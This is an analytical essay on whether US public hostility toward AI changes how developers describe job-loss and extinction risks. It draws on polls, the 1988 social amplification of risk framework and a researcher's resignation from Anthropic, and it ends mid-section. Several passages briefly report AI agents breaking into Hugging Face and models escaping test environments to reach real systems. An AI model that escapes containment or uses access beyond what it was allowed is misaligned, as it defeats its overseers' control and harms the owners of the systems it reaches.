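# How public backlash shapes what AI developers say about risks

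## Who is angry at AI companies, and how could that change what they say?

AI developers are companies that train leading artificial intelligence models. The best known include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. They have warned the public about their own product unusually often. Their executives have predicted that AI could put large numbers of office workers out of a job, and some have said that it could end in human extinction. Meanwhile, a backlash has grown, above all in the United States, with organized or widespread hostility toward AI and the companies that build it appearing in polls, protests, lawsuits, votes and occasionally violence.

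Developers work with new models before anyone else sees them, and much of what governments and workers know about coming risks is what developers choose to tell them, so it matters to them whether backlash changes what developers say. An executive facing an angry public might say less about those risks, say more, or tell voters one thing and investors another.

### Who speaks, and about which risks

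Most people hear a developer through its chief executive, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Cofounders, policy chiefs and researchers also speak publicly, and researchers sometimes depart from the company's position. The audience and the penalties for a false statement depend on the channel. An interview reaches a wide audience, and nobody checks it beforehand. In an essay or blog post, the executive controls every word. A witness who lies to a legislature risks prosecution. Developers also publish a system card with a major model, which reports the model's tests, abilities and known risks and is read mostly by specialists. A company that sells shares to the public must give buyers a prospectus listing the risks to its business. Investors can sue over what the prospectus leaves out, so it is worth comparing with what executives say in interviews.

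The harms also differ enormously in size. Disruptive risk is harm to jobs, incomes or institutions, such as mass unemployment, that society could survive. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, recalled two well-known examples: Amodei's May 2025 warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

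Catastrophic risk is harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column published in the run-up to the November 2026 midterm elections, describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives." Anthropic's head of alignment science, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, still works there. He publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. An executive can say a lot about extinction and little about layoffs, or the reverse, so it helps to track statements about each separately.

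### How hostile the public is

From February 27 to March 3, 2026, NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings toward 14 public figures, parties and other names, from very positive to very negative. For AI, 26% gave a positive rating, 46% a negative one and 27% a neutral one, with a margin of error of about three points. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had a worse balance of positive to negative ratings. Later in the same interview, 57% said that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits and 34% said the opposite.

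A single poll can mislead because answers shift with the wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that all recruited respondents at random. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. The wording mainly affected how many people gave a neutral answer. When pollsters offered that option, many people chose it, and the share with a positive view fell as low as 9%. But pollsters nearly always ask about AI and seldom about the companies. People can dislike the technology without being angry at OpenAI, so these figures are only a rough guide to hostility toward developers.

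The best data on how public opinion has changed come from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in the latest round, on June 22–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The figures are percentages.

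| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew worded the 2021 question a little differently, but that does not explain the jump, because the December 2022 round used the current wording and got almost the same result as in 2021. Since 2023 the share has moved by no more than two points. On this measure, it is hard to attribute changes in what executives said in 2025 or 2026 simply to rising public anger.

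The share of adults who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group. NBC's story on its spring poll, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, lists voters aged 18 to 34 among the most hostile groups, with negative ratings 44 points ahead of positive ones. Men over 50 were slightly favorable.

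Heavy users of AI view it somewhat less negatively than people who don't use it. In the spring figures in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, 34% of heavy users had a negative view, compared with 46% of non-users. Even among heavy users, only 23% had a positive view.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. The Associated Press story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), noted that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. Pew's February figure for "too quickly" was almost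 identical at 63% (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be worried about AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. In both 2021 and 2023, the share of Republicans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited was about 15 points higher than the share of Democrats, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* shows that the gap had closed by June 2025, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. A year later, as Roser noted, the figures were 56% for Democrats and 49% for Republicans.

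The partisan gap over the pace of AI may have widened quickly. At the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll that autumn, the figures were 76% and 54%. YouGov uses a panel of volunteers and AP-NORC a random sample, so the change may partly reflect the difference in method. It may also partly reflect Republicans' loyalty to President Trump, who spoke out against slowing AI down. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

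Americans are also more worried than most. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Stanford University's annual AI report, in which 64% of people in the United States said AI products made them nervous, compared with 52% across all the countries surveyed. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reported that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew polled. Pessimism about work is more widely shared. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) covered 37 countries, and its title states the main result.

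### What people object to

Pollsters for ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults on October 9–13, 2026, how high they considered the risk of each of several possible harms from AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems, 65% that it will eliminate many jobs, 62% that people will lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it will widen economic inequality. The smallest share, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction.

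A third of the country is still a lot of people, and a softer question gets a much higher figure. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and he read the 73% total as the share who believe there is a risk of extinction. That reading is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that they think extinction is likely. The ABC list is better for comparing fears with one another, and it shows about twice as many people worrying about jobs as about extinction.

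Parents' worries are prominent too. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* describes a summer 2026 survey in which Americans were most pessimistic about what AI would do to privacy and data security, followed by children's safety online and then jobs.

The fastest-growing complaint is about data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. A large one uses a lot of electricity and water, so neighbors worry about their power bills and their wells. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a March Gallup survey in which seven in ten adults opposed having one built nearby and only 27% were in favor. Strong opponents made up 48% of all adults. Fortune (2026) pointed out that only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant in the same survey.

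Annenberg's figure is lower, at 61% opposed, probably because its pollsters offered a neutral answer, which a quarter of respondents chose. Opposition in its polling had risen 12 points since the spring, while the Annenberg analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. observed that people's expectations of how AI would affect the country hardly changed. Opposition to data centers can therefore rise sharply without much change in beliefs about AI, which is evidence against executives' warnings being the main cause. Some of the opposition may also be shallow, since few people in CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* say they know much about the buildings.

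### How anger reaches a company

Developers need data centers for computing power, and data centers need permits from elected local officials. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a town of 12,000 near St. Louis voted out every council incumbent on the ballot in April 2026, after the council had approved a data center. Officials elsewhere may now be more reluctant to approve one.

Customers have been a weaker source of pressure on AI companies so far. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters had used ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini in the previous two or three months, slightly more than the 53% in an August 2025 survey. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' use of AI is rising while their views of it sour. On the whole, people who dislike AI have kept using it, though developers may still fear losing them later.

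Lawmakers can do more damage to AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Representative Ted Lieu has pushed for a "kill switch." According to Axios, the worst case for the labs is both parties rushing to slow or stop AI. Several states have also taken OpenAI to court.

Anger at AI companies has also led to an attack on an executive's home. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, setting an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. No one was injured. Police arrested him and found a document that discussed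 "our impending extinction" and contained threats against Altman. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, among other crimes.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that two days later, two people in their twenties allegedly fired at the house from a car, though it was unclear whether Altman was their target. Earlier that month, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who supported a data center, and had left a note reading "no data centers."

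A handful of people committed these acts, in a country where about half of adults are more concerned than excited about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned the attack on Altman's house. PauseAI, another campaign group, said the suspect had no role in the group, though he had joined its online forum and posted about 34 messages. Angelo quoted social media comments that cheered the attacker on, but such comments are poor evidence of public opinion because the people who post them are self-selected. Even a rare attack can change what executives think a public warning might set off. Altman responded within hours with a blog post that asked for calmer rhetoric.

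### What counts as understatement

Understatement means publicly presenting a risk as less likely or less severe than the speaker believes it is. Suppose that in 2025 an executive believes, and says, that there is a 30% chance of mass unemployment within five years, and in 2026 she tells an interviewer that the chance is 5%. If she still believes 30%, she is understating the risk. If new evidence has lowered her estimate to 5%, she has honestly changed her mind. If she instead fills her speeches with talk of medical cures but still answers "30%" when asked, she has changed her emphasis. If she stops discussing unemployment and declines to answer questions about it, she is staying silent. Silence may leave the public as uninformed as understatement does, but only understatement requires her to misstate what she thinks.

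Real cases are harder to judge because outsiders can't know what an executive believes. The useful evidence is indirect: internal messages that come out in court, remarks to investors or staff that differ from remarks to voters, or preparations that make sense only if the speaker expects the worst. New evidence can also justify a softer line. Angelo mentioned a survey of 6,000 executives, most of whom had seen little effect from AI on their operations, and a US unemployment rate of 4.3% in March 2026. Someone who lowered a forecast of job losses after reading those figures was not necessarily hiding anything.

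Judging whether a developer has softened a warning also requires an accurate account of the original. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in *Fortune* that Amodei had predicted the loss of half of all white-collar jobs. Three days later, in the same magazine, Angelo correctly reported that the prediction covered half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs. Anyone who relied on the first report would wrongly think Amodei had softened his prediction the next time he repeated it.

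### Three rival explanations

One hypothesis is that backlash leads AI companies to tone down their warnings. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, came close to recommending this a week after the attack on Altman's house. In remarks that Angelo quoted, he said some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences." He wanted the industry to explain better why AI would be good for families. If this is the main effect of backlash, warnings should soften after hostility rises, especially in statements that voters are likely to hear. Private remarks and legal filings should change much less.

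Backlash might instead lead to more warnings. When most of the public already worries about human survival, denying the danger may make a developer look dishonest, and admitting it could earn the developer credit and a say in the rules. Employees may also feel freer to speak once politicians are paying attention. Ortutay and Sanders noted in October 2026 that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. If this hypothesis is right, warnings should become more frequent and specific as hostility grows.

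Companies' warnings may also have little to do with public anger and more to do with other motives. A prediction that AI will replace half of a class of workers is also a claim about how valuable the product is, and Angelo suggested that such statements may help justify the companies' valuations. Axios noted that critics hear "fear-based marketing" when a company warns of catastrophe while spending heavily to speed development up. Competition could also be a motive, since strict rules may burden a rival more. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax," which gives a developer that wants his goodwill a reason to keep quiet whatever voters think. Warnings that follow these motives should rise and fall with funding rounds, product launches and negotiations in Washington.

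The hypotheses are hard to tell apart because a change in tone between 2023 and 2026 could have several causes. During those years the models improved, the companies raised enormous sums, and opposition to data centers grew rapidly. Checking whether the tone changed within a few weeks of a particular event is more informative, as is comparing what the same person told different audiences. Each hypothesis can also be partly right. For example, a company might play down layoffs, which voters fear for themselves, but keep warning about extinction, which helps it argue for regulation.

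## How does public alarm about a risk grow, spread and come back to the company?

How people react to a warning partly determines whether a developer gains by softening it or by repeating it. They often react much more strongly or weakly than experts think the danger deserves. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why, with a framework that describes how people and institutions strengthen or weaken signals about a risk, and how the resulting alarm or calm affects society and the economy.

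Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. By that calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 deaths equals the certain death of one person. Most people don't see the two as equal. They also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe.

The paper's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the paper, the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power, and caused operators around the world to run their reactors less. The paper suggests it might even have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. An analyst who counted only deaths, injuries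 and damaged property would have missed nearly all of these effects.

The public can also pay little attention to a danger that experts have documented well. In the 1980s, for example, few Americans worried about radon gas in their homes or about driving without a seat belt. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation, the weakening of a risk signal as it passes through society.

### How a signal passes from person to person

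The authors borrowed their central image from communications theory, in which a source sends a message to a transmitter, which alters it and passes it on. They call any person or organization that alters and passes on news of a risk an amplification station. These stations include the scientists who assess the risk, the institution that manages it, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and people's friends and colleagues.

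A message can change in several ways because it carries several kinds of meaning. Suppose the US Environmental Protection Agency measures the pollution from a factory. The measurement is a fact, the conclusion that the pollution threatens people's health is an inference, and the complaint that it exceeds the allowable level is a judgment. A newspaper might add a symbol by calling the owner "big business." Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message. The sender also matters, since people may believe an independent scientist but doubt a press release from the nuclear industry.

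A station goes through seven steps. For example, a woman living near Three Mile Island might hear that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode. She picks this report out from the other things she hears that day (filtering) and works out what it means (decoding). She judges how likely an explosion is, probably by a mental shortcut such as remembering other accidents (processing). She decides what the authorities should do about it (attaching values) and talks it over with her neighbors (interacting with peers). Then she decides to leave town (forming an intention) and leaves (action). If she phones her sister about the bubble, she also passes the signal on.

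### What makes people more alarmed

Few people experience a reactor accident directly, so most depend on what they hear. Kasperson and colleagues name four attributes of information that can increase alarm.

Heavy news coverage of a risk can frighten people even when each story is accurate, because it keeps their attention on the danger and reminds them of earlier failures. Reassuring stories may not cancel out frightening ones. The physicist Alvin Weinberg remarked that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

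Public disputes between experts also make people less sure that anyone understands the hazard, and make official spokespeople less credible. Where people already fear the risk, a dispute is likely to make them more afraid. Dramatization has a similar effect. For example, the report of the hydrogen bubble said that the reactor could blow its top off within two days. The last attribute is symbolism, as when the words "nuclear energy" make some people think of mushroom clouds, whatever the speaker meant.

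People who receive this information use mental shortcuts and their own values to decide which risks deserve attention. They also take cues from the groups they belong to. Once a risk becomes an issue in a political campaign, partisans' views harden and new facts have less effect. A place or technology can also acquire a stigma that leads people to avoid it, as the polluted neighborhood of Love Canal in New York State did.

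The remaining mechanism is signal value, what an event seems to reveal about future dangers. A train crash can kill many people without causing much public concern because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident may cause far more because people wonder whether the operators understand the reactor. Kasperson and colleagues listed five events with potentially high signal value and the message people might take from each.

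| Event | What people may conclude |
|---|---|
| A report that certain chemicals are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared |
| Regulators or company officials resign "in conscience" | The managers are concealing the risks, so they are untrustworthy |
| Chemicals have spread beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control |
| Scientists disagree over a study of disease | The experts do not understand the risk |
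| Regulators say a contaminant in the water is a very low risk compared with other risks | The managers do not care about the people who will suffer |

Alarm has consequences of its own, such as lost sales, new regulation, higher insurance costs, protests or sabotage. People notice these and react again, so the effects spread from the victims to the company and then to its whole industry. Switzerland once recalled and burned 200 tons of a soft cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by over 25%.

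Sometimes the reaction also changes the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks. According to Kasperson and colleagues, shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

### When public concern changes what experts report

Kasperson and colleagues also give an example of the public influencing the experts. Farmers and grain companies used ethylene dibromide, a chemical that causes cancer, to kill pests in soil and stored grain, and refiners added it to leaded gasoline. When the EPA acted on the chemical in 1984, Americans were intensely worried about contaminated food and groundwater. The agency therefore concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew people were also breathing in significant amounts from gasoline. From the start, politicians, journalists and the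 public heard about contaminated food and water but not about exposure from gasoline.

This example rests on a single case study, which the agency itself published. The EPA also regulated pesticides and fuels under different laws, which may explain part of the omission. But if the case study is correct, public concern affected the assessment before anyone had written a press release. The agency could report accurately on food and water and still leave people with a poor idea of how they were exposed. Similarly, an executive who discusses only the risks voters ask about would leave them uninformed about the others, even if she didn't understate any risk she mentioned.

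### What the framework implies for an AI developer

In the 1988 list, the scientist who assesses a risk and the institution that manages it are separate stations. An AI developer is both, and it also creates the risk by building the model. It tests the model before outsiders can and decides which results to publish. Kasperson and colleagues didn't write about AI companies, but their framework has several implications for these companies.

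The ethylene dibromide case suggests that public hostility would affect which risks a developer chooses to report more than the amount it reports. In 2026, Americans worried more about AI hacking computer systems and eliminating jobs than about extinction. A developer under pressure might therefore publish a great deal about hacking and much less about a danger few voters have heard of. An investigator would need to compare what the developer published with what its staff knew, as the case study did with the EPA, because counting warnings would not reveal the change.

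Reassuring the public probably won't help a developer much, because the developer has an obvious interest in doing so and fear is hard to undo. Telling people that AI is less dangerous than something else they accept could even backfire, as in the table's example of regulators comparing a contaminant with other risks.

A company has no easy way to respond when one of its own employees warns the public about a risk. If the company denies the claim, the dispute tends to increase alarm. If it agrees, people hear the claim from a second source, which makes them more likely to believe it. The risk draws the least attention when nobody speaks, so the company has a reason to discourage employees from speaking.

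Finally, alarm about one developer should hurt the others, as it did the French cheesemakers. Every developer therefore has an interest in what its competitors say. It might press them to be quiet, or join them in proposing common rules so that no company looks uniquely dangerous. These implications don't all favor softer warnings, and some could be wrong. For example, if worry about AI fell after developers ran a reassuring campaign, that would count against the claim that reassurance does little.

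### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X on September 8, 2026. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that both companies were racing toward AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability.

His third post, which appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), said that AI developers "earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear. He was accusing people he had worked among of understating the risk to the press.

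In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought this because researchers who see the hazards keep going, believing that a competitor would otherwise get there first. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

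Coxon was mostly describing what other people believed. He reported no accident and published no test results, so the credibility of his account depended heavily on whether those people would confirm it. Less than an hour and a half later, one of them, Anthropic's head of alignment science Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. As Stanciuc reported, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

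More people from the industry joined in over the next two days, and Zeteo collected their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who used to work at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view a common sentiment among her peers. Her colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that the fear was not marketing. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction, though he found the pace of development "frankly terrifying." Zeteo was looking for people who agreed with Coxon, so its list can't show how many of their colleagues did not agree.

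### How the message changed as it spread

Journalists and commentators altered the message, sometimes within a day. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's date. Hubinger had given more than 10% over ten years, to 2036, and Coxon had given a date but no number. Chen's summary correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger, but many people read only a headline. The summary also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic has "no plan," but he had written that it did not *yet* have one.

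Descriptions of Coxon's job changed too. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher, which makes it sound as if his job was to look for such dangers. *Fortune* published the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) under a headline about what he had seen in three years "at the lab," but those years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he had been at Anthropic for four months. Other people made him sound less authoritative than he was. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite after "six weeks on the job."

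These errors are small, but they show that the same signal can grow at one station and shrink at another. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worried about a more consequential change. Coxon had said that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. When people repeat the date but drop the "could," they turn a possibility into a deadline without any better evidence.

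All four attributes that Kasperson and colleagues describe were present, and volume was the most obvious. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views the day after he posted it, and Axios gave 142 million in its later column. The total had passed 150 million by the afternoon of September 10, according to Forlini (2026), and stood at 169 million in the copy that Osterhout reproduced on September 15. Most of the views therefore came in the first two days. Views count how often the post appeared on a screen, so the Associated Press probably overstated the audience when it said the post reached more than 100 million *people* overnight.

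Both the press and Jacob Coxon himself made his warnings about AI dramatic. The headline of TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) offered a date for humanity's possible extinction and named robots as the cause. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026), Coxon said that the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from *Terminator*. He also told CBS that AI was safe for people to use today, but that reassurance is harder to turn into a headline.

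The dispute was mainly about motives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. Coxon answered part of this criticism by telling Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and so gained nothing by raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however.

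### The reaction in Congress

Politicians responded within a day. Axios reported that Democratic Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first." Representative Don Beyer, a fellow Democrat, hoped such warnings would persuade his colleagues to regulate AI quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators the following week and, according to the Associated Press, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

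The most interesting reaction came from Ted Cruz, a Republican senator and one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in the AI race. He called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were necessary. His reaction can be traced roughly through the seven steps. He noticed the warning among that week's news (filtering) and took it as sincere rather than as an advertisement (decoding). He may have judged it more plausible because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July (processing). He called the danger frightening (attaching values) while members of both parties were doing the same (interacting with peers), and he said he wanted guardrails (forming an intention). The last step would be a bill or a vote.

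However, only Cruz's words are on record. We can only guess what he noticed, how he reasoned and whose opinion affected him, as we would with almost anyone. Even an action may be weak evidence of influence. Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence before Coxon resigned, so we can't simply credit the resignation for his new bill.

The four response mechanisms partly explain the reaction. Memories of the summer's incidents would have made the warning easier to believe. Associated Press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Group loyalties seem to have mattered little on the first day, when Republicans and Democrats sounded alike. By late September, far more Democrats than Republicans told pollsters that AI was advancing too fast, as Kasperson and colleagues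 would expect once a risk becomes a campaign issue. There is less sign of stigma, since people usually avoid what they stigmatize and Americans had been using AI more even as their opinion of it fell.

### What Anthropic replied

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered when the Associated Press asked for comment. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal technology blog, paddo (2026) reported that Anthropic then gave CBS a statement about having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry." Anthropic offered this reassurance just after its own alignment lead had said that the company had no plan yet. According to paddo, Dario Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

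In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a long essay published the day before, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, agreeing on common standards and limits among democratic countries, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably.

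Amodei's essay may not have been a reply to the uproar, so it is uncertain evidence that backlash makes executives more candid. He gives two reasons for changing his mind, and both predate the resignation. One is that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The other is the Hugging Face attack, after which he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. His plan, which has three stages and a firm commitment, also probably took longer than four days to prepare. The uproar may still have affected when he published the essay or how he worded it, but the dates alone can't settle that.

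The same caution applies to what Anthropic did later. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that independent evaluators had started work, and it proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits on self-improving AI. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. These were costly steps in the direction Coxon wanted, but they came after almost three months of other pressures, and nothing ties them to him in particular.

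A company can also agree with a critic about a danger without accepting the critic's remedy, and its candor can help it keep control over the response. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary. paddo contrasted this with Amodei's statement that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself.

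### Did the resignation reveal concealment?

According to the 1988 table, the public takes a resignation in conscience as a sign that managers are concealing risks. Coxon's remark about executives choosing their words for the press fits that reading, and so does how quickly his colleagues spoke up. Zeteo asked what had taken them so long.

But Anthropic had hardly kept the danger secret. Axios noted that Amodei and others had been giving its reporters similar warnings for years. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. If the company concealed anything, it was how frightened its staff were and how little they knew about solving the problem. Hubinger revealed more by admitting that there was no plan yet than by giving his percentage.

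A different row of the table fits better, where chemicals spread from a waste site and people conclude that the managers are not in control. A developer accused of hiding a danger can defend itself by publishing what it knows, but if people suspect that it has lost control, publishing may confirm their suspicion. When Anthropic's employees agreed with Coxon, their candor made what they said alarming.

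### How well does the framework hold up?

Kasperson and colleagues write that there is no such thing as "true" risk and "distorted" risk. This is hard to reconcile with the word *amplification*, which implies a baseline. In practice, they use experts' estimates as the baseline. They call a public reaction amplified when experts consider the risk minor, and attenuated when people neglect a hazard that experts have documented.

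Comparing public concern with expert estimates works well enough for radon, but experts have no agreed estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Hubinger's was above 10%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was reasonable, while Ball thinks the whole story deserves to be challenged. If Hubinger is right, the public's calm before September was attenuation and the 169 million views brought people closer to the facts, but if Ball is right, those views were amplification. We can't use the framework to tell who is right. It can still help with smaller comparisons, such as between what Hubinger wrote and how a headline reported it, because the original is available to check.

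The paper offers a partial defense. It argues that amplification may be a corrective, because the usual estimates leave out real losses such as those that followed Three Mile Island. A society that reacts strongly may be counting costs that the engineers ignored. But some of those costs exist only because people were afraid. If they count as part of the risk, any panic that does enough damage will appear justified by that damage.

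Another weakness is that the framework explains events better than it predicts them. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left it to "the test of time" to determine whether it could forecast public reactions. Coxon's resignation is a difficult test because the researchers Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma had already resigned with much the same message, and all three resignations belong in the same row of the table. By the count in paddo, Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 drew about 6 million views, and Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

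Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked afterward why this warning spread when so many others hadn't. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argued that the message was old and people were finally scared enough to believe it. paddo credited the colleagues who confirmed the warning. Each explanation fits the framework, which is part of the problem, since the framework doesn't specify in advance how much each factor should count. Volume is especially hard to interpret because it is both a cause and a sign of alarm. paddo's explanation can at least be tested. If it is right, the next researcher to resign in protest should attract far less attention when nobody still at the company agrees.

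X also combines what Kasperson and colleagues described as two separate channels, the news media and informal networks of friends and colleagues. On X, a researcher can address the public without a reporter, his colleagues can answer him in front of the same audience, and everyone can see how many others are paying attention. The framework still applies, but a company has much less time to prepare a response.

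Angela Bearth and Michael Siegrist (2022) also objected that the framework treats distrust as a defect. Kasperson and colleagues do list the erosion of public trust among the damaging effects of alarm, alongside higher insurance costs and riots. But distrust can be sensible. Someone who knows that a company profits from selling AI has good reason to discount its assurances that AI is safe.

Another assumption in the 1988 table, that distrust makes people more afraid, doesn't always hold for AI. Many people distrust the warnings, which can make them less afraid. A reader who thinks that talk of extinction is a sales pitch will discount it, whoever it comes from. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and still had to insist that he was not part of a marketing stunt.

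## When does a hostile public make silence cheaper than candor?

A company that knows about a risk can disclose it or keep quiet, and what it gains by keeping quiet depends on how people interpret its silence. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for companies selling goods or shares. They first found that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by hiding bad news.

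### Why hiding bad news can be pointless

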